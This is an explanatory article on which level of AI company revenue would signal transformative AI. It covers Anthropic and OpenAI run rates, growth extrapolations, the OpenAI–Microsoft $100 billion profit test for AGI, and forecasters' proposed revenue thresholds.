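# Which level of AI revenue would signal a transformed economy

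## What AI revenue measures and where it stands

AI revenue is the money customers pay to use artificial intelligence, mostly through subscriptions to assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude and through fees businesses pay when their software uses a model. These two American companies earn most of the revenue at the frontier of the field, and their combined sales have at least tripled every year since the start of 2024. People who forecast advanced AI extrapolate that growth to estimate when it will reach a revenue threshold, a level that would mean AI has transformed the economy or can transform it. Proposed thresholds range from about $100 billion to the output of the whole world, which is more than a thousand times as much.

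### Why forecasters watch revenue

Most measures of AI progress are tests. A benchmark counts how many problems on a fixed list a model solves, and developers can train toward that list, on purpose or by accident. A good score also leaves open whether anybody wants what the model does. Sales show that somebody does, because the buyers could have spent the money on something else. In August 2026 customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Much of the money comes from large accounts, and customers spending that much probably aren't buying just out of curiosity. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 brought it at least $10 million, according to *Anthropic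 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Revenue is also harder to game than a test score. A company has some freedom in what it counts as its own sales, but it cannot invent customers without committing fraud. Because revenue is measured in dollars, a forecaster can also compare it with the size of a company, an industry or the world economy, which there is no obvious way to do with a score of 90% on a mathematics test.

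You and Bye give a further reason, which is that revenue contributes to progress as well as reflecting it. Sales, and the investment they attract, pay for the computing power needed to make better models, which then sell more.

The main weakness of revenue as a measure is that it mixes progress, meaning that models can do more, with diffusion, meaning that more people use what models can already do. If progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while. If the two companies pass $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities then freeze, You and Bye still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. So a forecaster who sees sales triple in a year can't tell from that how much the models improved.

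### Transformative AI, a definition without a dollar figure

The change forecasters have in mind is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He meant AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

That is a very high bar. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show how large a change it meant, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

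Karnofsky also gave a longer version, which LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, reproduces. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of three descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
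- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

None of the three descriptions mentions revenue. The second mentions wages, but it concerns what AI could do rather than what anyone pays for it. Every revenue threshold therefore needs a reason to think that AI sales of that size go together with a change of the size Karnofsky meant.

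Revenue can be a misleading sign of transformation in two ways. AI might earn a great deal, as other successful industries do, and leave the world recognizably the same. Or the decisive step might come while sales are still modest. Open Philanthropy allows for this second case by comparing it to the industrial revolution. The revolution's effects may have been as good as guaranteed by 1810, but revenue that year would not have reflected most of them because they had yet to arrive.

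You and Bye don't specify exactly how AI revenue relates to economic output. They say only that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world, which is hard to dispute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a model that links AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. In this approach, revenue matters as a clue to what AI systems can do, and the rest of the economy may not have changed much yet.

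### Present revenue

AI companies usually quote their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Willison (2026) describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The companies seldom quote last year's sales because they are growing so fast that the figure is out of date by the time it appears.

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. EconoTimes explains that the company annualizes usage charges from a rolling 28-day window and subscription charges from one month. Anthropic cautions that the result is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard US accounting rules. Under those rules, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. If sales continued at October's pace through December, its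 2026 revenue would be roughly $53 billion, about two-thirds of the run rate, because sales were lower earlier in the year.

OpenAI's figure is smaller, and reports of it have conflicted. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explaining that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. That method includes the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, gives a slightly different account from The Information, which traced the number to one investor's estimate. The investor made that estimate after OpenAI's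 finance chief said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Either way, about $50 billion is the better figure for the end of September, and OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

The two companies' figures add up to about $131 billion for the autumn of 2026. The sum is rough because the figures are a month apart and the companies' accounting differs.

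The best series for growth over several years is the one You and Bye published in August 2026, which adds the two companies' run rates. The last column shows the annual growth factor, the number by which revenue is multiplied in a year.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth factor since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
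| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 |

The 7.5 is an annualized figure. Revenue rose 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, and at the same pace it would rise roughly 7.5-fold in twelve. The $105 billion is probably a little high. It uses a figure of over $40 billion for OpenAI in mid-August, and Dina cites a person with knowledge of that figure who said it included income from Microsoft's cloud sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

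Combining the companies' revenue matters because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking its rival. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, a factor of about 12. A forecaster who applied that factor to the whole industry would count customers who moved from one company to the other as new demand.

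Other sellers add less revenue than one might expect. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that the entire generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, after removing double counting. You and Bye, who cite the estimate, thought the total was approaching $200 billion by August. They add that every other company devoted to developing models had revenue below $1 billion a year when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026.

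### AI revenue beside the world economy

Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecasts, puts the total above $128 trillion, a difference too small to matter here. The IMF also publishes a figure of $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. AI companies collect revenue in unadjusted dollars, so the market-rate figure is the right comparison.

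On that basis, the two leading companies together earn about 0.10% of gross world product. The whole generative AI industry earns $175 billion, or about 0.14%.

Even these small shares somewhat overstate AI's place in the world economy. A run rate exceeds the year's actual sales, while gross world product is a full year's total. The World Bank, whose series appears in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, also defines GDP as the sum of the value that producers add, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. But an AI company's sales include money that it passes on to other firms for computing, so the 0.14% figure is only loosely a share of world output.

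### From a threshold to a date

Anyone who has a threshold, a present level of revenue and an annual growth factor can work out a date:

years = ln(threshold / present revenue) / ln(annual growth factor)

A threshold of $1 trillion is 7.63 times the present revenue of $131 billion. With an annual growth factor of 3, revenue would reach the threshold in ln(7.63) / ln(3) = 2.03 / 1.10, or about 1.85 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a growth factor of 2, it would take 2.9 years. With a factor of 1.25, which is in the range You and Bye give for mature technology giants, it would take 9.1 years.

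The time needed to reach a threshold depends on the threshold's logarithm. Making the threshold ten times larger therefore adds 2.1 years if revenue triples annually and 10.3 years if it grows by a quarter annually, whatever the original threshold was. People who disagree widely about the threshold can still name nearly the same date while growth is fast, but their dates can differ by decades once growth slows.

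You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue keeps tripling, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast, but it implies that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

The formula assumes that the growth factor stays constant, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Few companies with more than $1 billion in sales have ever doubled them in a year, and growth usually slows as a market fills up. The surge of 2026 may also be due to coding agents (programs that write software with little supervision), which became good enough for wide use in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch similarly lifted OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion annualized in 2023, but growth fell back to a factor of 3 in 2024. Whether growth slows again depends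 on how many more such advances are coming, for example in office work outside programming.

But forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record so far. Before the latest figures came out, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to each company's revenue and found that OpenAI's was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. It warned that growth this fast often slows and noted that the companies themselves expected less in 2026, about 2.2-fold for OpenAI and at most 4-fold for Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate then rose from about $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months.

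Recent growth rates vary widely. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, which is an annual growth factor of only 2.4. The rise was uneven. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a one-month surge and a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's revenue rose 70% over the third quarter, which would be a factor of more than 8 if that pace lasted a year. Because annual factors calculated from a few months of 2026 vary so much, factors measured over a full year or more are safer to extrapolate.

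### The proposed thresholds in order of size

- $100 billion of profit, a test in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. The revenue behind such a profit would be larger.
- Between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year earned by a single AI company.
- The revenue of the world's largest companies, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and above that the revenue of the largest industries.
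- A large part of the world's wage bill, which means tens of trillions of dollars.
- A large part of gross world product or, at the extreme, all $126 trillion of it.

Another proposal sets the threshold at the level of AI revenue that would accompany markedly faster economic growth. It has no fixed place in this order because that level depends on the value multiplier, the extra economic output that comes with each dollar of AI revenue.

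## The $100 billion profit test in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

The $100 billion profit test is the only threshold on the list that ever had legal force. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, tied the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the profits that OpenAI's systems could generate. The definition mattered because Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The clause no longer appears to be in force, but people still cite it, often incorrectly as $100 billion a year.

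### From the charter to the contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is demanding, but it doesn't mention profit.

The charter also committed OpenAI to making AGI benefit all of humanity, which was awkward because the company needed billions of dollars from investors. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a term sheet from August 2018 that advised investors to think of their money as a donation, since nobody could say what role money would play after AGI. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a "capped-profit" structure, in which investors could earn a return up to a limit and a nonprofit would receive the rest.

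Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as the charter does, with no dollar figure.

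This definition leaves plenty of room for argument, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft had much more to lose after investing a further $10 billion in January 2023. The companies' 2023 agreement added the profit test, which became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

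### What the test required

According to the report Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

The word "total" makes the $100 billion a cumulative sum, which could build up over many years. Because the test concerns the ability to earn that sum, OpenAI could in principle have passed it before earning the money, by showing that a system could earn it.

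The phrase "only when" makes the profits a necessary condition for AGI, without implying that they would be enough. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes the report in the same way: the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns for early investors. On that reading, the charter's definition still applied and the $100 billion was an additional requirement.

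Later reports omitted or changed much of this. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took the figure to be annual profit, but acknowledged that this was an assumption because the original article was behind a paywall. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that the companies would consider a model to be AGI as soon as it had generated $100 billion in profit. This version requires the model to have already earned the profit, rather than be able to earn it, and treats a necessary condition as sufficient.

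### Where the figure came from

The $100 billion figure came from the limits on investors' returns. According to Fortune (2023), the 2023 deal entitled Microsoft to nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment and reached a set cap. Profits beyond what investors and employees were due would go back to OpenAI, under the nonprofit's control.

The Musk trial revealed how large the caps were. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times the investment. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) cites an expert witness for Musk, who testified that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every party its target amount. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, 100 times the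 $60.8 million assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed.

The reported $100 billion is close to Microsoft's $92 billion and far below the $275 billion, so it probably covers Microsoft and a few of the earliest backers, but no public account gives a breakdown.

The profit threshold depends on how much investors put in and what multiple they negotiated. If Microsoft had invested twice as much on the same terms, its cap would have doubled and the threshold for AGI would have risen too, without any change in the technology. Microsoft's target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation adjustments. The 20% increases alone would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion after four increases. If the AGI test rose with the investors' entitlement, as the reported wording suggests, the definition of AGI was getting harder to meet every year for purely financial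 reasons.

The test's likely purpose was to protect investors. Once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay investors everything they were due, it could declare AGI without depriving them of the return they had bargained for. The $100 billion figure makes sense for that purpose, but nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of AGI's effect on the economy.

The $100 billion profit figure must also have looked remote when the companies agreed on it. In 2022, the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, a thousandth of that amount, according to deposition testimony reported by GeekWire. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said in 2019 that OpenAI's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was much of a constraint.

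### How much revenue it would take

Converting profit into revenue requires a profit margin. OpenAI was losing money when the test came to light, so any margin is hypothetical, but 25% is a reasonable one for a successful technology company. At that margin, $100 billion of profit in a single year takes $400 billion of revenue, eight times OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. (A company with $100 billion of revenue, the lower bound in a different proposal, would make only $25 billion.)

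A cumulative profit of $100 billion also takes $400 billion of revenue, but that revenue can be spread over any number of years. Over ten years it is $40 billion a year, less than OpenAI's present run rate. If sales stayed flat at $50 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the total in eight years without ever making $100 billion of profit in a single year.

With growth, total revenue over the next *t* years is

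total revenue = present run rate × (g^t − 1) / ln(g)

where g is the annual growth factor. Setting the total to $400 billion gives the middle column of the table. The last column shows when OpenAI would complete its first twelve months with $400 billion in sales. Both columns start at the end of September 2026 and assume a 25% margin throughout.

| Annual growth factor | $100 billion of profit in total | $100 billion of profit within one year |
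|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years (late 2028) | 2.3 years (early 2029) |
| 2 | 2.7 years (mid-2029) | 3.5 years (early 2030) |
| 1.25 | 4.6 years (spring 2031) | 9.8 years (mid-2036) |

The common misreading makes little difference to the date if revenue keeps tripling, because most of the cumulative profit would come in the final year. If growth slows to 25% a year, the misreading changes the date by about five years.

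The profit margin is the weakest assumption here. In late 2024, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. A company that spends everything it earns on computing power could reach $400 billion in sales with no profit. But the test concerned the profit the systems were able to generate, and OpenAI might have argued that they could be very profitable if it spent less on developing their successors.

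### How the clause ended

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI no longer made the final decision. The decision also mattered much less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and it could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before the 2030 expiry date. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud would last only until AGI.

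GeekWire reports that the same restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which were the original basis for the $100 billion figure. It is unclear what the panel was supposed to measure instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process "remains the same", again without giving the definition.

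The question lost most of its importance two months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a maximum total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also interpreted the phrase about technology progress as a reference to that clause.

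The contract still has a dollar limit, but it is no longer tied to AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a maximum of $38 billion according to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire. OpenAI would reach that maximum after $190 billion of sales.

### Was it a good test?

The best argument for a profit test is that it is hard to fake. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to lose, so they needed a standard that OpenAI couldn't meet just by announcing it had. Customers have to pay before a company can report a profit, and auditors check the accounts. An expert panel whose members and criteria are unknown offers much less protection against a dispute, especially since, according to The Decoder, the two chief executives did not share a definition of AGI.

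But this argument works much better for the version in the retellings than for the reported clause. Auditors can confirm that a company has made $100 billion, but judging whether its systems have the *ability* to do so requires a forecast of future prices, costs and competitors. The answer also depends on the period allowed, and the reported sentence sets no deadline. A product that earns $2 billion a year will generate $100 billion in fifty years. The full contract may have dealt with this. If it didn't, the companies would have ended up arguing about projections instead of intelligence.

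Companies can make this much money without AGI, which is a bigger problem with the test than the difficulty of checking it. In financial years ending between June 2025 and January 2026, net income was about $102 billion at Microsoft, $112 billion at Apple, $120 billion at Nvidia and $132 billion at Alphabet. Each made roughly as much in one year as the test required in total. None of them has brought about a change like the industrial revolution, although Nvidia's profits come largely from the AI boom.

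AGI could also exist without meeting the profit test. Several companies might develop it at about the same time and compete its price down to little more than the cost of running it, or one company might put all its income into research. In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI reserved the right to do the latter and warned that it might never make a profit. heise online raised the possibility that Microsoft might one day sell products containing something equivalent to AGI while the contract prevented anyone from calling it that.

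The test fits the charter fairly well as a minimum requirement, which is the role that "only when" gave it in the reported wording. The $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's gross world product, so a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should be able to earn it over a few years, unless competition was fierce. If OpenAI had declared AGI with no prospect of such profits, Microsoft would have had good reason to object.

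The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most of the work in the economy, but one or two successful product lines could earn $100 billion of profit. If OpenAI's revenue only doubles each year and its margins reach 25%, it could pass the test in 2029 by selling coding agents and chat subscriptions, while people still do most of the world's work.

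## One company earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion

Thomas Larsen, who helped write the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made his proposal in early 2026. It concerns how much the leading AI company will be earning when AGI arrives. Larsen puts this between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, which sounds too wide to be useful, but Anthropic would cross all of it in two years if it kept growing as fast as it had been. His argument runs as follows:

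1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

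Larsen defines AGI as the point at which AI research and development would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the humans did. This definition is much easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, and an AI company could meet it while most offices, hospitals and building sites carried on as before. Larsen thinks the choice of definition hardly matters, because he expects his argument to work for any reasonable one. That seems right near $10 trillion, but a company earning near $100 billion could easily meet his definition without meeting OpenAI's.

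AI systems don't seem to meet even Larsen's definition yet. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its former pace. If so, removing the AIs would cut the pace by about 40%, while removing all the researchers would presumably cut it by more.

### How close Anthropic is to the range

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, or 81% of the lower bound. Under Larsen's trend of tenfold growth a year, it would have risen from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $61 billion by then. But growth had slowed by the autumn. At its August to October pace, the run rate would reach $100 billion in late January 2027, so Larsen's date for the lower bound looks right to within a few weeks.

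The date for the upper bound is much less certain. The table starts from $81 billion and shows when Anthropic would reach three levels at different annual growth factors. The factor of 10 is Larsen's trend, and the factor of 2.4 is the pace from August to October. The factor of 6 is the middle of the range that the AI Futures Project assumed in August for the leading company's current growth.

| Annual growth factor | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
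|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | early December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6 | mid-December 2026 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 2.4 | late January 2027 | September 2029 | spring 2032 |

These dates are for run rates. Anthropic's calendar-year sales will fall far short of $100 billion in 2026 and will probably pass it in 2027.

### Will revenue keep growing tenfold?

Larsen himself calls this premise dubious. He expects growth to slow but doesn't know when, and he can imagine it continuing until AGI.

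A reply to his post argued that growth may slow because Anthropic's computing power will only roughly triple in 2027. To earn ten times as much with three times the computing power, the company would have to earn about 3.3 times as much from each unit. If the same thing happened in 2028, each unit would have to bring in about 11 times as much as at the end of 2026. Anthropic could avoid this problem in earlier years by moving computing power from other uses to serving customers, but it can move only so much. After that it has to charge more per unit, which customers will accept only if the models do more valuable work with it.

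This is a good argument, but it didn't predict 2026 well. The reply suggested that tenfold growth would be hard that year too, but Anthropic then tripled its revenue in three months. The writer admitted being surprised but stood by the reasoning.

Other participants looked for companies that had grown similarly fast. Zoom doubled its sales in a quarter during the pandemic, and Moderna multiplied its sales by about 2.5 in a quarter of 2021, starting from roughly $7 billion a year. Growth at both companies then slowed abruptly. But the pandemic had created the sudden demand for their products, while demand for Anthropic's came from improvements in the products themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence that Anthropic's growth will collapse too.

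The people selling Anthropic's shares expect nothing like Larsen's trend. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) relays figures that Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock market listing, gave to a prospective investor:

- $52 billion in 2026
- $136 billion in 2027
- $442 billion in 2029
- more than $600 billion in 2030

The implied growth factor for Anthropic's annual sales is 2.6 in 2027, averages 1.8 over the next two years and falls to about 1.4 in 2030. If it then stayed at 1.4, annual sales would pass $1 trillion in 2032 and $10 trillion near the end of the 2030s.

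Anthropic itself had earlier expected $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms*. On Larsen's trend, its run rate would climb from $1 trillion to $10 trillion during that year, and the year's sales would come to about $3.9 trillion, almost 20 times the company's forecast. Duprey adds that Anthropic was using its forecast to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. Anyone who believed Larsen's trend would pay far more. By October, some of Anthropic's backers doubted that it could reach even $2 trillion, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data*.

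Goldman's figures are far below the trend, and they deserve more weight because a bank selling shares has reason to be optimistic. But a company about to go public may also prefer targets it is sure to beat, and Anthropic's expectation for 2026 turned out to be far too low. Growth between Goldman's path and Larsen's seems most likely, which leaves several years of uncertainty about when Anthropic would reach $1 trillion.

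Larsen's trend extrapolates a single company's sales, so it requires Anthropic to leave its main rival far behind, as well as demand for AI to keep exploding. By the end of 2028 Anthropic would be earning $10 trillion a year, compared with the $800 billion given for OpenAI in another reply. One odd result, according to the same reply, is that OpenAI could then make a great deal of money by selling its computing power to Anthropic instead of serving its own customers.

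### Where the two bounds come from

Larsen sets the lower bound at $100 billion because AGI arriving at less revenue than that would mean AGI in 2026, which he thinks is possible but unlikely.

This is a judgment about dates, so Larsen assumed that AGI won't come before the end of 2026 when he chose the bound, rather than inferring it from revenue. Someone who thought AGI was likely at $30 billion could have used the same trend to predict it for mid-2026. Nothing in particular happens at $100 billion, and a company selling popular coding agents can reach that revenue while its human researchers remain indispensable, as Anthropic nearly has.

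The argument for the upper bound is stronger. A company earning $10 trillion would have revenue equal to roughly a tenth of gross world product. Larsen reasons that the AI industry as a whole would then be earning between half and all of gross world product, which is hard to imagine without AGI.

Larsen assumes that the industry is five to ten times as large as its leader, but at present it is less than three times as large. Anthropic had about 60% of a combined run rate of $120 billion in late July 2026, or about $72 billion, according to Axios (2026). The whole generative AI industry was earning between $175 billion and $200 billion that summer, according to estimates given by You and Bye. If the ratio stayed the same, the industry would earn about $26 trillion when its leader earned $10 trillion. That is a fifth of today's gross world product, which would be a huge change, but most of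 the economy would still lie outside AI companies' sales. A leader's revenue of $10 trillion is therefore less clearly a ceiling than Larsen suggests.

### Is the argument circular?

One critic compared Larsen's reasoning to watching a puppy double in size over a few weeks, concluding that it will outgrow every dog in the world, and then inferring that it must be a mutant because only a mutant could grow that large. Similarly, if Anthropic can reach $10 trillion only by building AGI, then predicting that it will reach $10 trillion already assumes that it will build AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI is twenty years away will expect revenue growth to stop before $10 trillion.

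Larsen's side has a fair answer to the puppy comparison. People know that puppies stop growing because they have seen many of them, but nobody knows of a size at which AI revenue has to stop growing, since AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. The critic accepted this and said that the case for AGI should then rest on what AI could do, and that the revenue trend adds nothing to it.

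People who disagreed about when AGI would arrive also had different expectations for AI sales in 2026, and a ninefold rise in ten months should move them all somewhat toward earlier dates. But the rise can't settle the disagreement, because an industry with $1 trillion of revenue is compatible with AGI in either 2028 or 2045. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can watch revenue grow for quite a while yet without having to give up that date. The trend becomes strong evidence only when revenue exceeds what AI short of AGI could plausibly earn.

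### Kokotajlo's two-way test

In the same thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed whether any such level exists. He separated two questions: whether AGI would bring in enormous revenue, and whether enormous revenue would require AGI.

He is confident that AGI would bring in the revenue, and thinks a company that built it would pass $1 trillion fairly quickly, then $10 trillion and then $100 trillion. He finds it trickier to infer AGI from revenue. He argues that to earn $10 trillion, Anthropic would have to sell Claude to nearly every part of the economy, and Claude would have to be very useful there for customers to pay so much. If Claude still lacked some important human ability, it would be shut out of the industries and jobs that need that ability, which would keep revenue below $10 trillion.

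Anthropic has nearly reached **$100 billion** in revenue without AGI, so a company with AGI could surely reach it too, but reaching it doesn't require AGI. At most, we can infer that a company with far lower sales probably hasn't built AGI, and even that inference fails if the company has just built it and is keeping it for its own research.

**At $1 trillion**, AGI would probably still be enough to generate the revenue, though perhaps not immediately. The sum is only 0.8% of gross world product, but Anthropic would need about 12 times its October revenue to reach it. Under Larsen's definition, AGI would also be especially good at AI research, so a company might well use its scarce computing power for research instead of selling it.

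Revenue at this level probably wouldn't signal a transformed economy, because You and Bye expect a trillion-dollar industry even without further progress. One company earning $1 trillion would be stronger evidence, but a product can be worth that much without replacing the people who use it.

The $1 trillion level is worth taking seriously because someone in a position to know expects the industry to pass it soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast on a podcast that AI companies would together be earning trillions of dollars a year by 2030. The industry's revenue would grow from $175 billion in June 2026 to $2 trillion at the start of 2030 if it doubled each year. Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing him, but his forecast requires much slower growth than the recent trend.

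The date when AI revenue reaches $1 trillion also depends on whose revenue is counted. If revenue tripled annually, the whole industry would reach that sum in early 2028, Anthropic and OpenAI together in the second half of 2028, and Anthropic alone in early 2029.

**At $10 trillion**, it becomes plausible that a company would need AGI to earn that much, but other participants found two exceptions. First, Claude could be earning a tenth of gross world product while electricians and plumbers still did much of their jobs by hand, and it wouldn't count as AGI under a definition that included physical work. Second, an AI could be superb at engineering, medical advice, legal work and the like but mediocre at everything else. One participant guessed that the world already spends around $10 trillion on such expertise, and the AI might collect much of that money if it had no competitors.

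Kokotajlo conceded much of this, agreeing that AI not too different from today's might reach $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for another decade. He suggested limiting Larsen's argument to the next few years. If Anthropic or OpenAI reaches $10 trillion by 2029, he said, slightly improved versions of current models can't be the explanation, because nobody would have had time to build all the products, reorganize the industries and outcompete the older firms. An AI that could simply take over a professional's job would need much less of that preparation.

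This revision improves the argument a lot because it makes the speed of growth part of the test. Revenue of $10 trillion in 2029 would be strong evidence of AGI, while the same revenue in 2040 might come from slow adoption. The revision also weakens the argument as a forecast, which now depends on Anthropic staying close to the tenfold trend that Larsen himself doubts.

### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's model

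Larsen's range links revenue to AI ability only loosely. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to make the link more exact by adding revenue to its forecasting model (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The model predicts when a company will build an Automated Coder. At this milestone, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This resembles Larsen's definition of AGI, but it applies only to coding, one part of AI research.

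The model measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The revenue method then has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that relates the index to the annualized revenue of the leading model developer. (Chip makers such as Nvidia don't count.)
2. Guess how much that developer will be earning when it builds an Automated Coder.
3. Read off the curve the index score that goes with this revenue.
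4. Use the rest of the model to predict when AI will reach that score.

So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If this continues,

index points needed = 15 × log₁₀(target revenue / present revenue)

$1 trillion is 12.3 times $81 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 12.3 is 1.09, which corresponds to about 16 points on the index. The lower bound of Larsen's range, $100 billion, is 1.4 points away, and the upper bound, $10 trillion, is 31 points away. In August the best models scored 161, and the index was rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, gaining 16 points would take 13 months, until December 2027.

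This date must match the one from Larsen's trend, because if the index rises 15 points a year and revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, revenue grows tenfold every year. The index changes the forecast only if AI's rate of improvement changes. If companies built fewer data centers, for example, the model would predict slower growth in both the index and revenue. If AI began to speed up AI research, the model would predict faster growth in both. Extrapolating from revenue alone can't include either effect.

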